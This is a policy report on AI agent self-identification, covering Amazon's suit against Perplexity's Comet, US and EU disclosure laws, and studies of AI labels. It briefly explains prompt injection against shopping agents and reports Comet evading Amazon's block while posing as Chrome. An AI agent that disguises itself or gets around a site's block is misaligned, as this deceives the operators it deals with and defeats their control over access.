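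### Amazon's case against Comet

Perplexity also makes Comet, a browser with a built-in agent that can shop for its user. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The agent takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions. Amazon's servers therefore communicate only with the user's computer.

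*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, gives Amazon's version of events. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts it managed. It agreed to stop, and not to use agents in Amazon's store without an agreement. In August 2025, Amazon noticed the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser shopping there while identifying itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past the block. According to PPC Land's summary of Amazon's later complaint, Perplexity's chief executive "did not deny" that Comet was shopping without identifying itself.

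Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves in the user-agent line, forbid them to imitate human behavior, and require them to answer truthfully when the site checks whether a visitor is human, according to ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*. ConductAtlas tracks the terms of 352 platforms and lists this provision as unique to Amazon. Other platforms may have similar rules in different words, but private rules of this kind don't seem to be common yet.

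Amazon sued in November 2025, mainly under US and California laws against computer hacking. The case has changed direction several times since:

- In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon customers' accounts. As Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains, the court found that an agent may break the law by entering an account against the website's wishes, even with the customer's permission.
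- Later that month, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order before it took effect, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).
- On August 4, the Ninth Circuit threw the order out. It held that the agent is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, is the one who gains access to Amazon's computers.
- On September 10, it left that ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).
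- On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint in which it relies on contract law instead. It also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, as Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports.

The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether an agent has to identify itself. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges' statement that they were ruling only on the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws. The judges added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its site through its terms of service. That could leave the shopper responsible if her agent doesn't identify itself. She agreed to Amazon's terms, probably without reading them, and may not know what her browser puts in its user-agent line.

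Perplexity could identify Comet's agent if it wanted to. Its servers already take part in each task, so they could keep the signing key and produce the signatures. A key stored on every user's computer would be easy to steal.

### Must a shopper's agent announce itself?

Perplexity argues that an agent acting for a user has the user's permissions, as dig.watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports. By that reasoning, a customer doesn't have to announce herself when she shops on Amazon, so her agent doesn't have to either. In court, Perplexity compared its agent to the Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Comet's agent does much more than display pages, and that Perplexity had described the agent as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The judges didn't choose between these descriptions.

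Amazon prefers to compare shopping agents with food delivery apps, which deal openly with the restaurants whose meals they sell. Kaba says that knowing which visitors are agents lets Amazon monitor them, restrict those that put customers' data at risk and talk to their developers about problems. He also complains that Comet may miss the best price or delivery option, and doesn't offer to add an item to an existing delivery.

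The internet security blog Educated Guesswork notes that Amazon's complaint mixes three issues: security flaws in Comet that endanger its users, the loss of Amazon's personalized shopping experience, and Comet's use of Chrome's name. Only the last is directly about identification. The security argument also supports identification, because a retailer that learns of a dangerous flaw in one company's agent needs to know which visitors are using that agent. The argument about personalized shopping is weaker, since a customer who sends an agent to buy batteries has presumably decided she doesn't need Amazon's recommendations.

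Advertising gives Amazon another reason to want shoppers to look at its pages themselves. eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that shopping agents threaten Amazon's ad revenue because they can skip sponsored products.

The main difficulty is that an agent that identifies itself to Amazon is also asking for permission. Amazon's spokespeople say agents should "operate openly" and respect a retailer's decision on whether to take part. Its new policy for agents that work for its sellers likewise requires them to identify themselves as automated and to stop when Amazon asks. TechCrunch's *Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic browsing* noted early on that if Comet identified itself, Amazon could block it.

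Amazon's treatment of other companies' software suggests that it might well have done so.

| Software | Did it identify itself to Amazon? | What Amazon did |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages to answer questions | Yes, by name | Told it in robots.txt to stay out |
| Comet's shopping agent | No, according to Amazon | Blocked it for less than a day, then sued |
| Meta's Muse | No, according to Amazon | Asked Meta to withdraw it, then blocked it |

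TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents. Of the three agents in the table, only ChatGPT-User identified itself, as Amazon says it wants agents to do, and Amazon asked it to leave. Comet's agent was still free to shop on Amazon after the August ruling. Other developers could easily conclude that identifying an agent to Amazon isn't worth it.

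Amazon's own "Buy for Me" button sends an agent to buy from other companies' websites. Dozens of online retailers objected after finding their products listed on Amazon without their consent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s AI agents spark backlash from retailers* (2026). Amazon may still be right about Comet, but this suggests that a company's view of whether agents need permission depends on whether it is the one sending them.

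Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, sees no easy answer. He asks why the law shouldn't support Amazon's clearly stated wishes. But if every website could set binding conditions on visits, ordinary users would risk breaking a contract each time they opened a page.

### Where identification earns access

Other sites reward agents that identify themselves. In October 2025, the month of Kaba's letter, Amazon's cloud division began offering a browser for AI agents that signs its requests. It advertised that agents would face fewer CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out. A developer might add signatures just to avoid these puzzles, since an agent that gets stuck on one can't complete the purchase.

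The incentive to disclose is stronger when an agent has to pay. Software that goes through a checkout at high speed looks much like a thief testing stolen cards, so a legitimate agent gains a lot by showing that it isn't one. Visa and Mastercard both introduced schemes for this in 2025.

Visa developed its Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare. Visa vets an agent, which then signs its requests to shops much as in the steps above. The signed text also indicates whether the agent is only browsing or is ready to pay. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and issues them tokens that stand in for the customer's card number. In both schemes, someone other than the developer vouches for the agent, which doesn't happen with an ordinary signature.

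Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, adds proof of what the buyer agreed to. If she is present, she signs the final basket and price. If she isn't, she signs instructions beforehand, such as to buy four winter tires for no more than $600, and the agent has to stay within them. The protocol can also show the card network that an agent was involved and whether the buyer was present. Unlike the owner who took the phone call, a tire shop selling online through this scheme would know that the buyer was using an agent, and it would have her signature if she later disputed the price.

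OpenAI designed its Agentic Commerce Protocol with the payments company Stripe. Under the protocol, ChatGPT sends the seller an order with a payment token that works only for that seller and up to a set amount, and the seller accepts or declines. The order arrives through a channel built for agents, so the seller can't mistake it for a human visit. But OpenAI scaled back its own checkout in March 2026 and let merchants send buyers to their usual checkout pages, so joining a scheme doesn't guarantee that purchases will go through it.

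Most adoption figures for these schemes count partners. Google, for example, announced its protocol with more than 60 organizations. A partner may never process an agent's purchase, so these counts are evidence of interest but not of use.

Payment schemes also tend to produce late disclosure. An agent that compares prices at 20 shops and buys from one needs to identify itself only to that one. The other 19 may never learn that a machine looked at their prices. Visa's scheme also lets agents identify themselves while browsing, but they have less to gain from doing so then.

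### When hiding pays

The formula for phone calls also applies to websites, where p is the chance that a site detects an agent that hasn't identified itself. Suppose an agent that passes for a human earns its developer 100 and a detected one earns nothing. The developer then earns more on average by not identifying the agent if p is lower than the share of that 100 it would lose by identifying it. The values below are illustrative.

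| What the site does with an identified agent | Developer's profit from identifying | Silence pays if the chance of detection is |
|---|---|---|
| Lets it skip the CAPTCHA | 105 | never |
| Shows it slightly worse prices | 90 | below 10% |
| Charges it a substantial fee | 60 | below 40% |
| Blocks it | 0 | below 100% |

Very few agents will therefore identify themselves to a site that blocks every agent that does, no matter how well the site detects agents. To get agents to identify themselves, the site has to admit at least some of those that do.

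Detection seems fairly good at the largest sites. Amazon recognized both Comet and Muse, although it says neither identified itself. A small shop has no security team to trace suspicious visitors and has to rely on whatever its web host or a company like Cloudflare provides.

Sites also hesitate to restrict unidentified visitors, because most of them may be customers. Suppose a shop has 1,000 such visitors, of whom 50 are agents, and a CAPTCHA would turn away 80% of the agents and 2% of the people. It would stop 40 agents and lose 19 people. If each person brings in $5 of profit, the CAPTCHA costs $95, or about $2.38 per agent stopped. If half the visitors are agents, the same CAPTCHA stops 400 agents and loses 10 people, at a cost of about 13 cents per agent. As agents become common, sites will find it cheaper to restrict visitors who don't identify themselves, and agents will have more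 reason to sign. More machine callers reduced the penalty for disclosing on the phone, and more agents on websites can also increase the penalty for not disclosing.

Identification can cost the buyer money even where the site lets her agent in, because the shop may use what it learns to charge her more. Agents from an expensive subscription service probably have well-off users, and the shop can identify the service from the agent's signature. Signed instructions could reveal more. If the tire shop can read that the driver will pay up to $600, it has little reason to offer $560. A well-designed scheme would therefore hide her limit from the seller until the price is fixed.

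A site can also try to manipulate an agent it recognizes. It might show the agent a page with a false claim that only two sets of tires are left, or with hidden text telling it to choose the most expensive set. The second trick, called prompt injection, works because a language model can mistake text on a page for an instruction from its user. Kaba cites press reports that Comet was vulnerable to such attacks. They can also work on unidentified agents, but a site that knows which company's agent is visiting can choose the attack that works best on that agent. It can also show human visitors a normal page, which makes the attack harder to discover.

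A developer with millions of users can compare the prices that a shop shows its agents, and send its customers elsewhere if the prices look inflated. But to find out whether human shoppers get a better price, it would have to visit the shop at least occasionally without identifying itself.

An agent can also identify itself by signing its requests to a shop that lets signed agents skip the CAPTCHA, then pose as an ordinary browser at a shop that blocks agents. Unless a law required agents to identify themselves everywhere, the number of agents able to sign would therefore overstate how often website operators know that a machine is visiting.

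## Laws that require machines to identify themselves

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires AI agents to identify themselves everywhere. Lawmakers have written narrower disclosure duties, which differ mainly in what triggers them. The table shows how each would apply to the call in which an AI agent haggled over winter tires, if the shop were in that rule's jurisdiction.

| Rule | Who must disclose | What triggers the duty | Penalty and enforcer | Would the shop owner learn that a machine was calling? |
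|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | Anyone using a bot online | Intent to deceive in a sale or an election | The section names neither | No |
| Utah's AI chapter | Businesses using AI with consumers | A clear question, or certain professional services | Up to $2,500 per violation; state consumer agency | Probably not, even if he asked |
| Maine's consumer law | Anyone using AI in trade with consumers | A reasonable consumer might think it human | Reportedly up to $1,000; state attorney general | Probably not |
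| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | The AI system's provider | Direct interaction with a person, unless the AI is obvious | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; national authorities and the EU's AI Office | Yes |
| Companion chatbot laws in 12 states | Chatbot providers | The conversation itself | Varies by state | No |
| US telephone rules | Callers using an artificial voice | The call itself | FCC fines; lawsuits by states and individuals | No, only who was responsible for the call |

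### California: a ban on deception

California's law took effect in July 2019. Legislators drafted it partly to stop automated accounts from interfering in elections, according to *No Bots About It*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online with the intent both to mislead someone about its artificial identity and to deceive them about the content of the message in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. A company whose sales bot calls itself Jane but describes the product accurately arguably doesn't violate the law, because it deceives customers only about the bot's identity. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

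The law doesn't seem to cover phone calls. "Online" means on a public-facing website or application, according to the definitions in the California Legislature's *California AB 410* (2025), a bill to amend the law. Even in a web chat, the haggling agent probably wouldn't have broken the law, because it told the tire shop owner nothing false about the tires or the money. The status line of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) shows that the bill stalled in committee in August 2025.

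### Utah: a duty to answer

In Utah, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose its use if the customer asks. The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires the question to be a "clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether the other party is human. An indirect question such as "Are you married?" wouldn't count, although many people use such questions to find out.

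In Utah, people in licensed occupations must disclose their use of AI at the start of a high-risk interaction, even if no one asks. Examples include interactions in which the AI collects health data or gives financial advice that a client might rely on for a major decision. Mental health chatbots must also disclose that they are AI without being asked, under the Utah Code's *Disclosure requirements* (2026).

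Utah also protects businesses that disclose more than the law requires. If the AI clearly identifies itself at the outset and throughout the interaction, the state can't take action against the business for breaking the disclosure rules. This protection is useful because a model may answer wrongly when someone asks whether it is an AI. A business can't escape Utah's consumer laws by arguing that the AI, not an employee, made a false statement.

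The tire shop owner probably couldn't use Utah's law even if he asked the agent outright. The law defines generative AI as a system designed to simulate conversation with a consumer, and in this deal the consumer is the driver. If the shop had used an agent to answer her call, she could have asked and the shop would have had to tell her.

### Maine: the reasonable consumer

Maine's law covers both text and voice, according to the definition in the Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025). FindLaw's *Maine Revised Statutes Title 10. Commerce and Trade § 1500-DD* gives the full wording, which prohibits using a chatbot or other computer technology in trade with a consumer in a way that might lead a reasonable consumer to believe it is human, unless the consumer gets a clear and conspicuous notice. The law requires this notice even if the consumer doesn't ask, and a violation doesn't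 require proof that the business meant to deceive.

A deployer in Maine can comply with the state's disclosure law either by giving notice that the agent is a machine or by using an agent that nobody would mistake for a person. The law has been in force since September 24, 2025, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*. The maximum penalty is $1,000, according to CompliancePoint's *Maine's New AI Transparency Law*, a vendor's article.

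Public Citizen, a US consumer group, has published a stricter model law. A business that gives notice could still violate it if the consumer might still reasonably believe that the other party was human. That would address agents that disclose at the start of a call and then use human-sounding fillers such as "um" and "mm-hmm".

### The European Union: a duty to tell

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design the system so that they are told it is AI. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. On the tire call, that would be the calling service, even if another company made the underlying model. A business that only uses a finished system has no duty under this paragraph, so if a landlord uses an email agent, the vendor is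 responsible for the disclosure.

EU lawmakers amended the AI Act this year but didn't delay the disclosure duty in Article 50(1), which has applied to systems that talk to people since August. The amendments gave some existing systems until December 2 to add machine-readable marks to the content they generate, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

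The Act never mentions AI agents, as the Irish law firm William Fry points out in *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*. The Commission filled the gap with guidelines under which an agent that makes bookings, negotiates or buys things must disclose that it is artificial and say on whose behalf it is acting. A provider that can't predict whom its agent will contact must make the agent identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person, including a person acting for a company. The tire shop owner would therefore learn at the start of the call, before he had named a price, that software was bargaining for the driver.

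The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The duty to name the person behind the agent is most open to challenge, because Article 50(1) itself is about telling people that they are dealing with AI. The Commission approved the text on July 20 but said it would apply only after formal adoption, once translations were ready (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). By November 5, the Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offered translations and described the guidelines as adopted.

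The Commission expects a spoken disclosure at the start of a phone call. It does not consider a special tone enough on its own, nor a notice in the terms and conditions or a vague word like "assistant". The freight chatbot's introduction as "intelligent customer service" might well fail this test.

One notice is usually enough, but the Commission wants reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or AI companions. The system must also identify itself whenever someone asks what it is, or when the conversation suggests the person is likely to be confused. This requirement could apply to a question like "Are you married?", which doesn't trigger disclosure under Utah's rule.

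Cortland's Guinness calls reached pubs in Ireland, an EU country, about four and a half months before Article 50 applied. If someone repeated the calls today, an agent that disclosed it was AI only when asked would not meet the Commission's standard.

### When AI is obvious

A provider doesn't have to disclose AI that would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The Commission sets out how a provider should judge this:

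1. Work out who is likely to encounter the system, including people it wasn't intended for.
2. Consider how much an average member of that audience knows and notices. If children, elderly people or people with disabilities are likely to be among them, assume less.
3. Ask whether that average person would recognize the AI in this particular setting. There should be "almost no doubt left".

The provider must be able to demonstrate the answer. A coding assistant available only to professional developers passes, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game, but a help-desk chatbot on a public website doesn't. The Commission adds that people who know AI agents exist may still not recognize one when they meet it, which fits the results of the online team experiment.

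A robotic voice probably doesn't make AI obvious enough for calls to the general public to qualify for the exception to disclosure. The Commission says providers can't rely on that exception where vulnerable people might not recognize the AI. A debt collector using a plainly synthetic voice would therefore still need to disclose the AI, whereas under Maine's law the voice alone might be enough.

The Act also exempts AI that the law authorizes for investigating crime, such as an undercover agent in an online chat. It exempts systems used only for scientific research too, so researchers may still test whether people can tell a conversational AI from a human without disclosing which one they are talking to.

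### Companion chatbots: repeated notices

Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which people talk to for friendship, romance or support. The lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson compare them in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

All twelve laws require a clear statement that the user is talking to AI. Some require it at the start, while others require repeated or continuous notices during long conversations, often with stricter rules for children. Repeating the notice makes more sense in long conversations than on a two-minute call, since users can become less sure over time that they are talking to AI.

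Washington's law goes furthest because it will require providers to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, while several other states prohibit this only with children. Washington's rule is close to the proposal that AI models should always admit to being AI when asked, though a ban on false claims still seems to allow evasive replies.

These laws wouldn't help the tire shop owner. Most cover only chatbots that seem human and build a relationship over several conversations. Five states define chatbots more broadly, as any bot that simulates human conversation, but exempt those used for business purposes. Hawaii is the only one of the twelve states without such an exemption.

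### AI voices on the telephone

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 is the main US law on automated calls. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under that law, according to an FCC notice. Callers therefore generally need a person's consent before using an AI-generated voice to call a mobile phone or a home. They must also say who is responsible for the call, according to JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions*.

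Businesses get less protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) explains that the law mainly protects them from automated calls to mobile phones. The calling service could call the tire shop's landline without consent, but would need consent to call the owner's mobile. On either line, the agent would have to say who was calling, but wouldn't have to say that it was a machine.

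Even this depends on how the government defines a robocall. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a call in a cloned voice isn't legally a robocall unless the caller also used an autodialer, equipment that generates and dials random or sequential numbers. An agent that phones one shop for one customer doesn't need an autodialer. But the FCC's draft order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), counts any call with an artificial voice as a robocall, however the caller dialed it. A calling service is safer following the FCC's reading, since the FCC enforces the rules.

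In August 2024, the FCC proposed requiring callers that use AI voices to disclose this at the start of each call. It acknowledged in its Federal Register notice (2024) that existing rules require callers to identify themselves but not the technology they use. The proposal excluded AI that answers incoming calls, so it would not have required a bank to tell customers who phoned it that they were talking to an AI.

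The FCC doesn't seem to have adopted a requirement to disclose AI in robocalls. Its draft order for a meeting on September 30, 2026 dealt with how people withdraw consent to robocalls, and its summary lists no duty to disclose AI. The QUIET Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human. Congress had held no hearings specifically on robocalls by May, and the bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January.

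Federal action could also weaken the state laws. In December 2025, FCC chair Brendan Carr said the agency would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state rules (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*).

From January 1, 2027, California will require companies with more than $500 million in revenue to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes or arrange a call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The law doesn't require companies to identify the AI, though customers who are offered a person can guess that they have been talking to a machine.

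### What the laws leave out

Utah's and Maine's laws are written for cases where a business uses AI with a consumer. When a consumer sends an AI agent to a business, the shop owner is the one who doesn't know a machine is involved, and those laws give him little or no protection. The EU's rule covers this case because it protects anyone who interacts with the AI, whether at home or at work.

Article 50(1) doesn't protect websites or other agents. The Commission's guidelines exclude exchanges between machines when the output isn't meant to reach a person, so Amazon couldn't use the article to make a shopping agent identify itself to its servers. When the agent that asked about Guinness prices reached a hotel's automated receptionist, there was no person to inform. But a provider can't know in advance whether a person will answer, so under the guidelines the agent should identify itself anyway.

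California's law could in theory apply more widely, because it defines "person" to include companies, so a retailer might count as the party that a bot misled. The retailer would still have to show that the bot's user meant to deceive it about the content of a message, and a false browser name alone may not be enough to prove that.

Under the AI Act, people who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have the duties of a professional user. The driver wouldn't have to tell the shop owner that she was using an agent, but the company that provides the agent would still have to make it identify itself. If she built the agent herself from a freely available model, there might be no such company. The Commission says that suppliers of open-source components aren't covered unless the component is itself an AI system. It is unclear whether she would then become a provider, and few regulators would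 pursue such a small case.

The same question applies to the Guinness calls, because Cortland built his agent on another company's voice platform, and either he or that company might count as the provider. The exemption for personal use might not help him, because it covers only the duties of people who use a system.

These laws also leave a gap when a person approves the AI's output. An employee who checks an AI's draft and sends it is the one communicating with the customer, so the Commission doesn't require disclosure. The same goes for a call center worker who uses an AI tool to decide what to say. Utah's definition likewise covers only AI that works with "limited or no human oversight".

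To prevent abuse, the Commission says that a person must properly review the output and send it, and that the mere possibility of human review doesn't count. It doesn't say how much time or thought the review must involve. An employee who approves 200 emails an hour has 18 seconds for each. If the landlord's office had worked this way, the tenant might have received the same mistaken promise about her rent without anyone being required to mention AI.

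### Enforcement

No fine or judgment under the California, Utah, Maine or EU disclosure laws seems to be widely known, and nobody appears to have published data on how many agents comply. The EU's rule has applied for only four months, but California's is more than seven years old.

Enforcement against illegal robocalls is better documented, and it has been poor. According to the Congressional Research Service, illegal robocallers rarely pay their fines. The FCC can't sue to collect the fines, so it must refer cases to the Department of Justice. The department actively pursued two of nine cases the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023. Many illegal callers are overseas. Americans still received 4.2 billion robocalls, legal and illegal, in April 2026.

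Regulators enforce the rules more successfully against companies they can find. In 2024, Lingo Telecom agreed to pay $1 million after carrying robocalls that used a cloned voice and a false caller ID. In August 2025, the FCC also removed more than 1,200 phone providers from its robocall database, which prevents other networks from accepting their calls. Losing its connection is a greater threat to a calling service that needs a phone company than a fine it may never pay.

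A large fine can amount to little per call if regulators penalize few calls. If an agent gains $60 on each call by concealing that it is a machine, the difference between the tire shop's two discounts, a $2,500 fine would cancel that gain only if the regulator penalized at least about one call in 42. With a $1,000 fine, it would have to penalize about one in 17. The EU's maximum fine is much higher for big companies, but for small ones it is the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover. A startup with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000.

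Violations are easiest to catch when the public can call the agent. An inspector can phone a dentist's office, listen to the greeting and ask whether the voice is human. Outgoing calls are harder to test because the deployer chooses whom to call. The EU lets anyone with grounds to suspect a violation file a complaint, but people who believe the caller was human have no reason to file one.

### Objections from industry

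Companies that operate nationally complain that they must follow many different rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states this year and describes the result as increasingly fragmented. Fragmentation is a stronger objection to detailed rules about children or record-keeping than to identification rules. A deployer that announces its AI at the start of every conversation, keeps a label visible and has the agent answer truthfully would satisfy most of the identification rules described here.

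A developer may also not know whom its agent will contact. Lawyers at William Fry observe that the Commission's answer extends the duty from cases where contact with a person is certain to cases where it is only plausible. Some agents will therefore identify themselves needlessly to answering machines. But a developer can add a disclosure more easily than the person answering can tell that one is missing.

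People can also stop noticing repeated notices. The Commission warns of this "banner blindness" and asks for notices proportionate to the setting. Some people with speech disabilities use an artificial voice to say their own words, and a disclosure law without an exemption could make them identify themselves as machines. In its 2024 proposal, the FCC planned to exempt their calls from its consent and identification rules.

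### The free-speech objection

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts allow more compulsion in commercial speech. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could require lawyers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in their advertising to prevent deception, as long as the requirement wasn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

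"This is an AI" is short and factual, so a rule requiring it on sales calls seems likely to pass. A seller could object that the disclosure is a heavy burden if it cuts sales by four-fifths, as it did in the loan experiment. A state would answer that customers are entitled to act on a fact about the caller. That answer is harder to defend if the machine is as competent as a person and customers are turning down a good offer out of prejudice.

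The closest precedent may be *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). The Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of past donations had reached charities, but it indicated that the state could make fundraisers disclose that they were professionals. Requiring callers to say what kind of caller they are is therefore easier to defend than requiring them to recite facts that may put listeners off.

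States also need a better reason to require disclosure than public curiosity about whether a machine is involved. In 1996, a federal appeals court blocked a Vermont rule requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, holding that consumer curiosity alone wasn't enough. A state defending an AI disclosure law would have a stronger case if it cited people who relied on a machine's promise or gave it private information because they thought it was human.

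Political speech has stronger protection. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court upheld the right to hand out anonymous campaign leaflets. Enforcing a bot-labeling rule might reveal who is behind an account, even though the label itself doesn't. A person wrongly accused of being a bot may have to give up her anonymity to prove she isn't one. California's law requires an intent to deceive, which reduces that risk but also makes the law very hard to use against a company that lets its customers assume they are talking to a person.

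## When identification should be compulsory

If public curiosity isn't a good enough reason to make AI agents identify themselves, disclosure theory can help find a better one. Four questions cover most of the ground:

1. Does the deployer lose by disclosing? A service that books restaurant tables loses almost nothing, so it will probably disclose anyway and a law would add little.
2. Do counterparties fail to draw the inference from silence? If everyone already assumed that an unannounced caller was probably a machine, an announcement would tell them nothing new.
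3. Does hidden machine use harm anyone outside the conversation? If it doesn't, a refund or a lawsuit between the two sides may be enough.
4. Can anyone detect a breach? If not, the law binds only honest deployers, and people who have heard of it may trust a silent machine more than before.

A mandate has its best case when all four answers are yes.

People do seem to miss the inference, at least in writing. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans short policy arguments written by an AI model. Of those who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the argument, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure. The survey dates from July 2024, and readers are probably more suspicious now. Companies that buy AI systems have a similar problem. According to *When Life Gives You AI* (2026),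 suppliers can advertise their best benchmark scores and say little about limitations, and buyers' suspicion often fails to get suppliers to disclose the rest.

### Who pays for a hidden machine

Harm to outsiders is easy to overlook because each person loses little. Suppose the tire shop gets 100 calls, 89 from people and 11 from machines. Ten of the machines don't disclose that they are machines, and the eleventh has yet to decide. The owner can't tell callers apart but knows how many machines don't disclose. As before, he would take $80 off for a human and $20 off for a machine.

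If the eleventh machine discloses, it gets $20 off and the other 99 callers get about $73.94 off each. If it stays silent, all 100 get $73.40 off. The machine gains $53.40 by staying silent, the other callers lose about 54 cents each, and the owner neither gains nor loses. Nobody would sue over 54 cents, or even notice it, so private complaints won't stop the practice.

So far the money has only changed hands. The waste begins when the owner gets tired of guessing which callers are machines and stops answering numbers he doesn't know. He and a human customer then both lose the whole benefit of a deal, and nobody using a machine gains what they lost.

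### What disclosure can cost

A mandate can also prevent good deals if people turn down a competent machine only because it is a machine. The best-known evidence is now mainly of historical interest. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to exploit the other. Everyone played at least 50 rounds with either another person or a bot that learned during play. The researchers told about half the players the truth about their partner and misled the rest.

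Bots that passed for human got more cooperation than real humans did, mainly because cooperation between people declined over the game. When players knew they faced a bot, cooperation dropped by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the advantage. Players remained prejudiced against bots even after experience with a cooperative one. The researchers told another 190 players that people do better when they treat the bot as a human, but this made essentially no difference.

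The players who cooperated more also tended to earn more, so the prejudice probably cost them money as well. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues therefore ask whether people might agree to let machines hide what they are. People can't consent call by call, because asking them would reveal the machine. A society would have to agree in advance, much as orchestras agreed to hold auditions behind a screen to prevent prejudice.

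The orchestra comparison doesn't fit the tire call very well. The jury chose to use the screen and can still hear everything it needs to judge the playing, while the shop owner didn't choose the concealment and may need to know whether anyone will honor the price. Haggling also differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides lose when cooperation breaks down. If the driver loses her $80 discount because of disclosure, the shop owner keeps the $80, so the mandate causes a net loss only if the sale falls through.

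### Labels and persuasion

The evidence that labels protect people from manipulation is poor, though this is a common argument for them. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, AI-written arguments raised support for a policy by 9.74 points out of 100 on average, and labeling them as AI-written made no significant difference.

In a newer experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat live with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. The bot shifted opinions by 12.6 points without any disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. A third group saw the same label together with the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. Their opinions shifted by 6.3 points, about half as much.

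In every group, 98% or 99% of participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot. They learned nothing new from the label, so the result is weak evidence about agents that people mistake for humans. It is better evidence that knowing a machine's goal matters more than knowing that it is a machine.

Deployers won't volunteer their instructions, since participants who saw them thought worse of the campaign and wanted stiffer penalties for it. A law against manipulation would therefore have to require deployers to state their purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to the EU's rules on political advertising, which make advertisers name the sponsor. They add that someone must be able to audit the statement, because a deployer can lie.

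A rule requiring agents to disclose their full instructions suits political campaigns better than bargaining. If an agent calls to buy tires for a driver, those instructions would include the most the driver is willing to pay, which no human buyer has to reveal.

### When a platform gains from a declaration rule

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, analyze a platform such as YouTube that must decide whether creators have to declare AI use. They conclude that a required declaration is optimal only when AI's quality and its cost saving are both intermediate. The model runs as follows:

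1. The platform decides whether to require declarations and sets a penalty for hiding AI.
2. Each creator makes a video by hand or with AI. Under the rule, a creator who uses AI also decides whether to declare it.
3. Viewers value a handmade video at 1 and an AI video at v, which may be higher or lower. If the video carries an AI label, they value it at only a fraction of v. The fraction varies between creators, because some audiences mind AI more than others.
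4. With or without the rule, the platform has a detector that catches some AI videos and labels them. Under the rule, a creator caught hiding AI also pays the penalty and loses viewers' trust.

Let s be the money a creator saves by using AI, as a share of what she earns from a handmade video. In the main case of the proof, the platform gains from the rule when:

1 − s < v < 1 + s

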